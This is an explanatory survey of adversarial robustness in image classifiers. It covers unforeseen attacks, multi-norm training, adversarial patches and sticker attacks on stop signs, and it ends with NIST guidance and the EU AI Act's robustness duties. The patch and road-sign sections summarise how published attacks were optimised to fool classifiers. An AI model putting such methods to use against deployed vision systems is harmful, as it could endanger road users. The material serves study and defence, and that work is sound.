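The methods that raised L∞ accuracy on RobustBench did not always help against attacks outside the standard test. Small residual networks scored better than large ones, even with L∞ training. Training on a million generated images raised the average score, but in networks trained on LPIPS attacks it clearly lowered the worst scores under StAdv and ReColor.

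### Unforeseen attacks

A designer can train against any attack on a published list, but a real attacker may invent a new one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests networks on attacks that were not used in their training. It uses L1 and elastic attacks, an attack on the JPEG encoding, and three attacks that add fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker uses gradients to choose details such as the brightness of each snowflake.

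These are their results for a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. As in *MultiRobustBench*, the last three columns compare each network with specialists:

| L∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
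| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

L∞ training helped against every group of attacks, but raising the training budget beyond about 8/255 steadily reduced the benefit against attacks other than L∞. The network trained at 16/255 did better than the one trained at 4/255 under L∞ attacks but worse under all the others, so an evaluator who tested only with L∞ attacks would have preferred the 16/255 network. Training on L2 attacks gave a higher score on the unforeseen attacks than L∞ training did, up to 50.7.

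In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and tested networks on all of ImageNet with eight of them. This time they reported plain accuracy. They also ran a study with people to check that the altered pictures still showed the same thing. The JPEG attack has its own column here because it changes the comparison:

| Network and training | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | JPEG attack | Average of the other seven | Average of all eight |
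|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 19.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but for these two ResNet-50s its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. In the last row, a large modern network with no adversarial training has no measured robustness to L∞ attacks, yet it withstands the other seven attacks slightly better than a smaller network trained against L∞. The large network also learned from much more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It does show that L∞ accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a network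 withstands other kinds of attack.

Data augmentation can also help. Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training on CIFAR-10 with an augmentation method called PixMix. At 8/255, average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train on several types of attack at once. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two ways to do this in 2019. In both, the trainer runs a separate attack on each image for every norm, then trains on either the average loss or the highest. If the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks reach losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the average method trains on 0.7 and the maximum method on 1.0. With these three norms, both methods need about three times as much computation for the attacks as training on a single norm.

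Pratyush Maini and colleagues build a single perturbation instead of one for each of the three norms. At each step, their method tries a move for every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Divyam Madaan and colleagues save more computation by picking one norm at random for each image. They also train a noise generator and penalise the network if its outputs differ between the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image.

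Madaan and colleagues' method, which trains on attacks in three norms, produced the network with the highest average score in *MultiRobustBench*, 67.76, with 88.87% clean accuracy. A network of the same design trained only on L2 attacks came second, with a score of 65.44 and 91.79% clean accuracy. Training on three norms seems to have raised the average score by about two points and lowered clean accuracy by about three, though the two networks also used different extra images. Without extra images, the three-norm network scored 63.54 and had 81.45% clean accuracy.

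It is also uncertain how much training on several norms helps against unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ and L2 attacks together, which took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best score from 50.7 to 50.9. Kaufmann and colleagues report a far larger gain on CIFAR-10, where Madaan and colleagues' method scored 51.1% and the best network trained on one norm scored 21.4%. But elsewhere in the same paper, they report 45.8% for an L2-trained network of the same design, which would reduce the gain to about five points.

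### Adversarial patches

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can replace part of the picture altogether. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed such a patch in *Adversarial Patch*. Their patch p should make a classifier choose a target class whatever else is in the picture, so they looked for the p that maximises

average over images, positions and transformations of log P(target | image with p inserted),

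where the transformations rotate and resize the patch. This is the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle, with the average now also taken over the background. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because an ImageNet classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, and so learns to find the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

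"Adversarial Patch" describes a printed patch optimised against five ImageNet classifiers at once. One of the five labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was also on the table, the same classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests on 400 images for each patch size, the patch worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. A patch optimised against four of the classifiers also fooled the fifth, but it had to be larger. On a phone app not used in the optimisation, the printed patch worked only when it filled much of the picture.

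### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered real stop signs for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A perturbation on a real sign has to work at many distances and angles, leave the background alone, and be strong enough for a camera to pick up. They looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + printing error + average over photographs of loss(altered photograph, target class).

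M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and the second term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The photographs showed signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and Eykholt and colleagues added artificial variations in brightness and cropping. To choose the mask, they first let the attack change any part of the sign, but favoured changes to few pixels. They then placed sticker shapes over the areas where the changes were concentrated, and made the stickers look like graffiti.

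They attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves and knew completely. LISA-CNN recognised 91% of ordinary American signs in its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, recognised 95.7%. These are the shares of pictures in which the attack succeeded:

| Alteration | Classifier | Still photographs | Video frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
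| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |

A typical wrong answer was a 45 mph speed limit sign. But Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, so the classifiers never had to find the sign.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a car needs an object detector, which must find the sign in the whole scene and then label it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because neat cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector's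 boxes are often off-centre, which may disrupt the pattern. They also suggest that detectors benefit from working with more pixels and being able to use the sign's surroundings.

Nobody had optimised those stickers against a detector, so the test shows only that they did not transfer to the detectors tested. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might not be immune, and Eykholt and colleagues later reported extending their method to YOLO. Neither group tested whether a car would fail to stop.

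Later work on signs often tests attacks only digitally. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests digital stickers covering about 5% of the image. It argues that printing and photographing them would only weaken the attack, so the measured accuracy is a lower bound for real signs. That is reasonable for the stickers tested, but a better attack could reduce accuracy further. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes a simpler attack that puts one or two plain black or white stickers in the same place on every sign.

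### Whether small perturbations matter

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers are seldom limited to small-norm perturbations. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. They thought most papers on defences studied an abstract game not tied to a specific security problem. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues found that attackers mostly get past machine learning systems with simple tricks, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences low priority.

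Researchers who use the norm ball reply, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2019, that it is a minimal test a secure classifier should pass. This reply is strongest where attackers submit digital files, because someone uploading a picture to a filter controls every pixel value and can use a small perturbation as easily as a large one. It is weaker for road signs, because an attacker with a sticker cannot make tiny changes to the pixel values the camera records.

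Gradients may matter even if most attackers never compute them. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could make a patch and share it online for others to print. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter pixels to try to get past ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance.

Passing the minimal test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The networks trained at larger L∞ budgets did better on the L∞ test but worse on the others, so optimizing only for the standard score may make a classifier less secure overall.

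### What official texts ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025. It classifies the attacks, listing adversarial examples under evasion, and defines the terms. The aim was to give people writing later standards a common language. An announcement circulated by Auburn University calls the report "voluntary guidance". The report prescribes no test and sets no minimum robust accuracy.

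Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifetime. It lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses that providers must address, "where appropriate", with measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't specify a perturbation norm or budget, an attack to test against, or a pass mark. The European Commission is to encourage the later development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

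These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.
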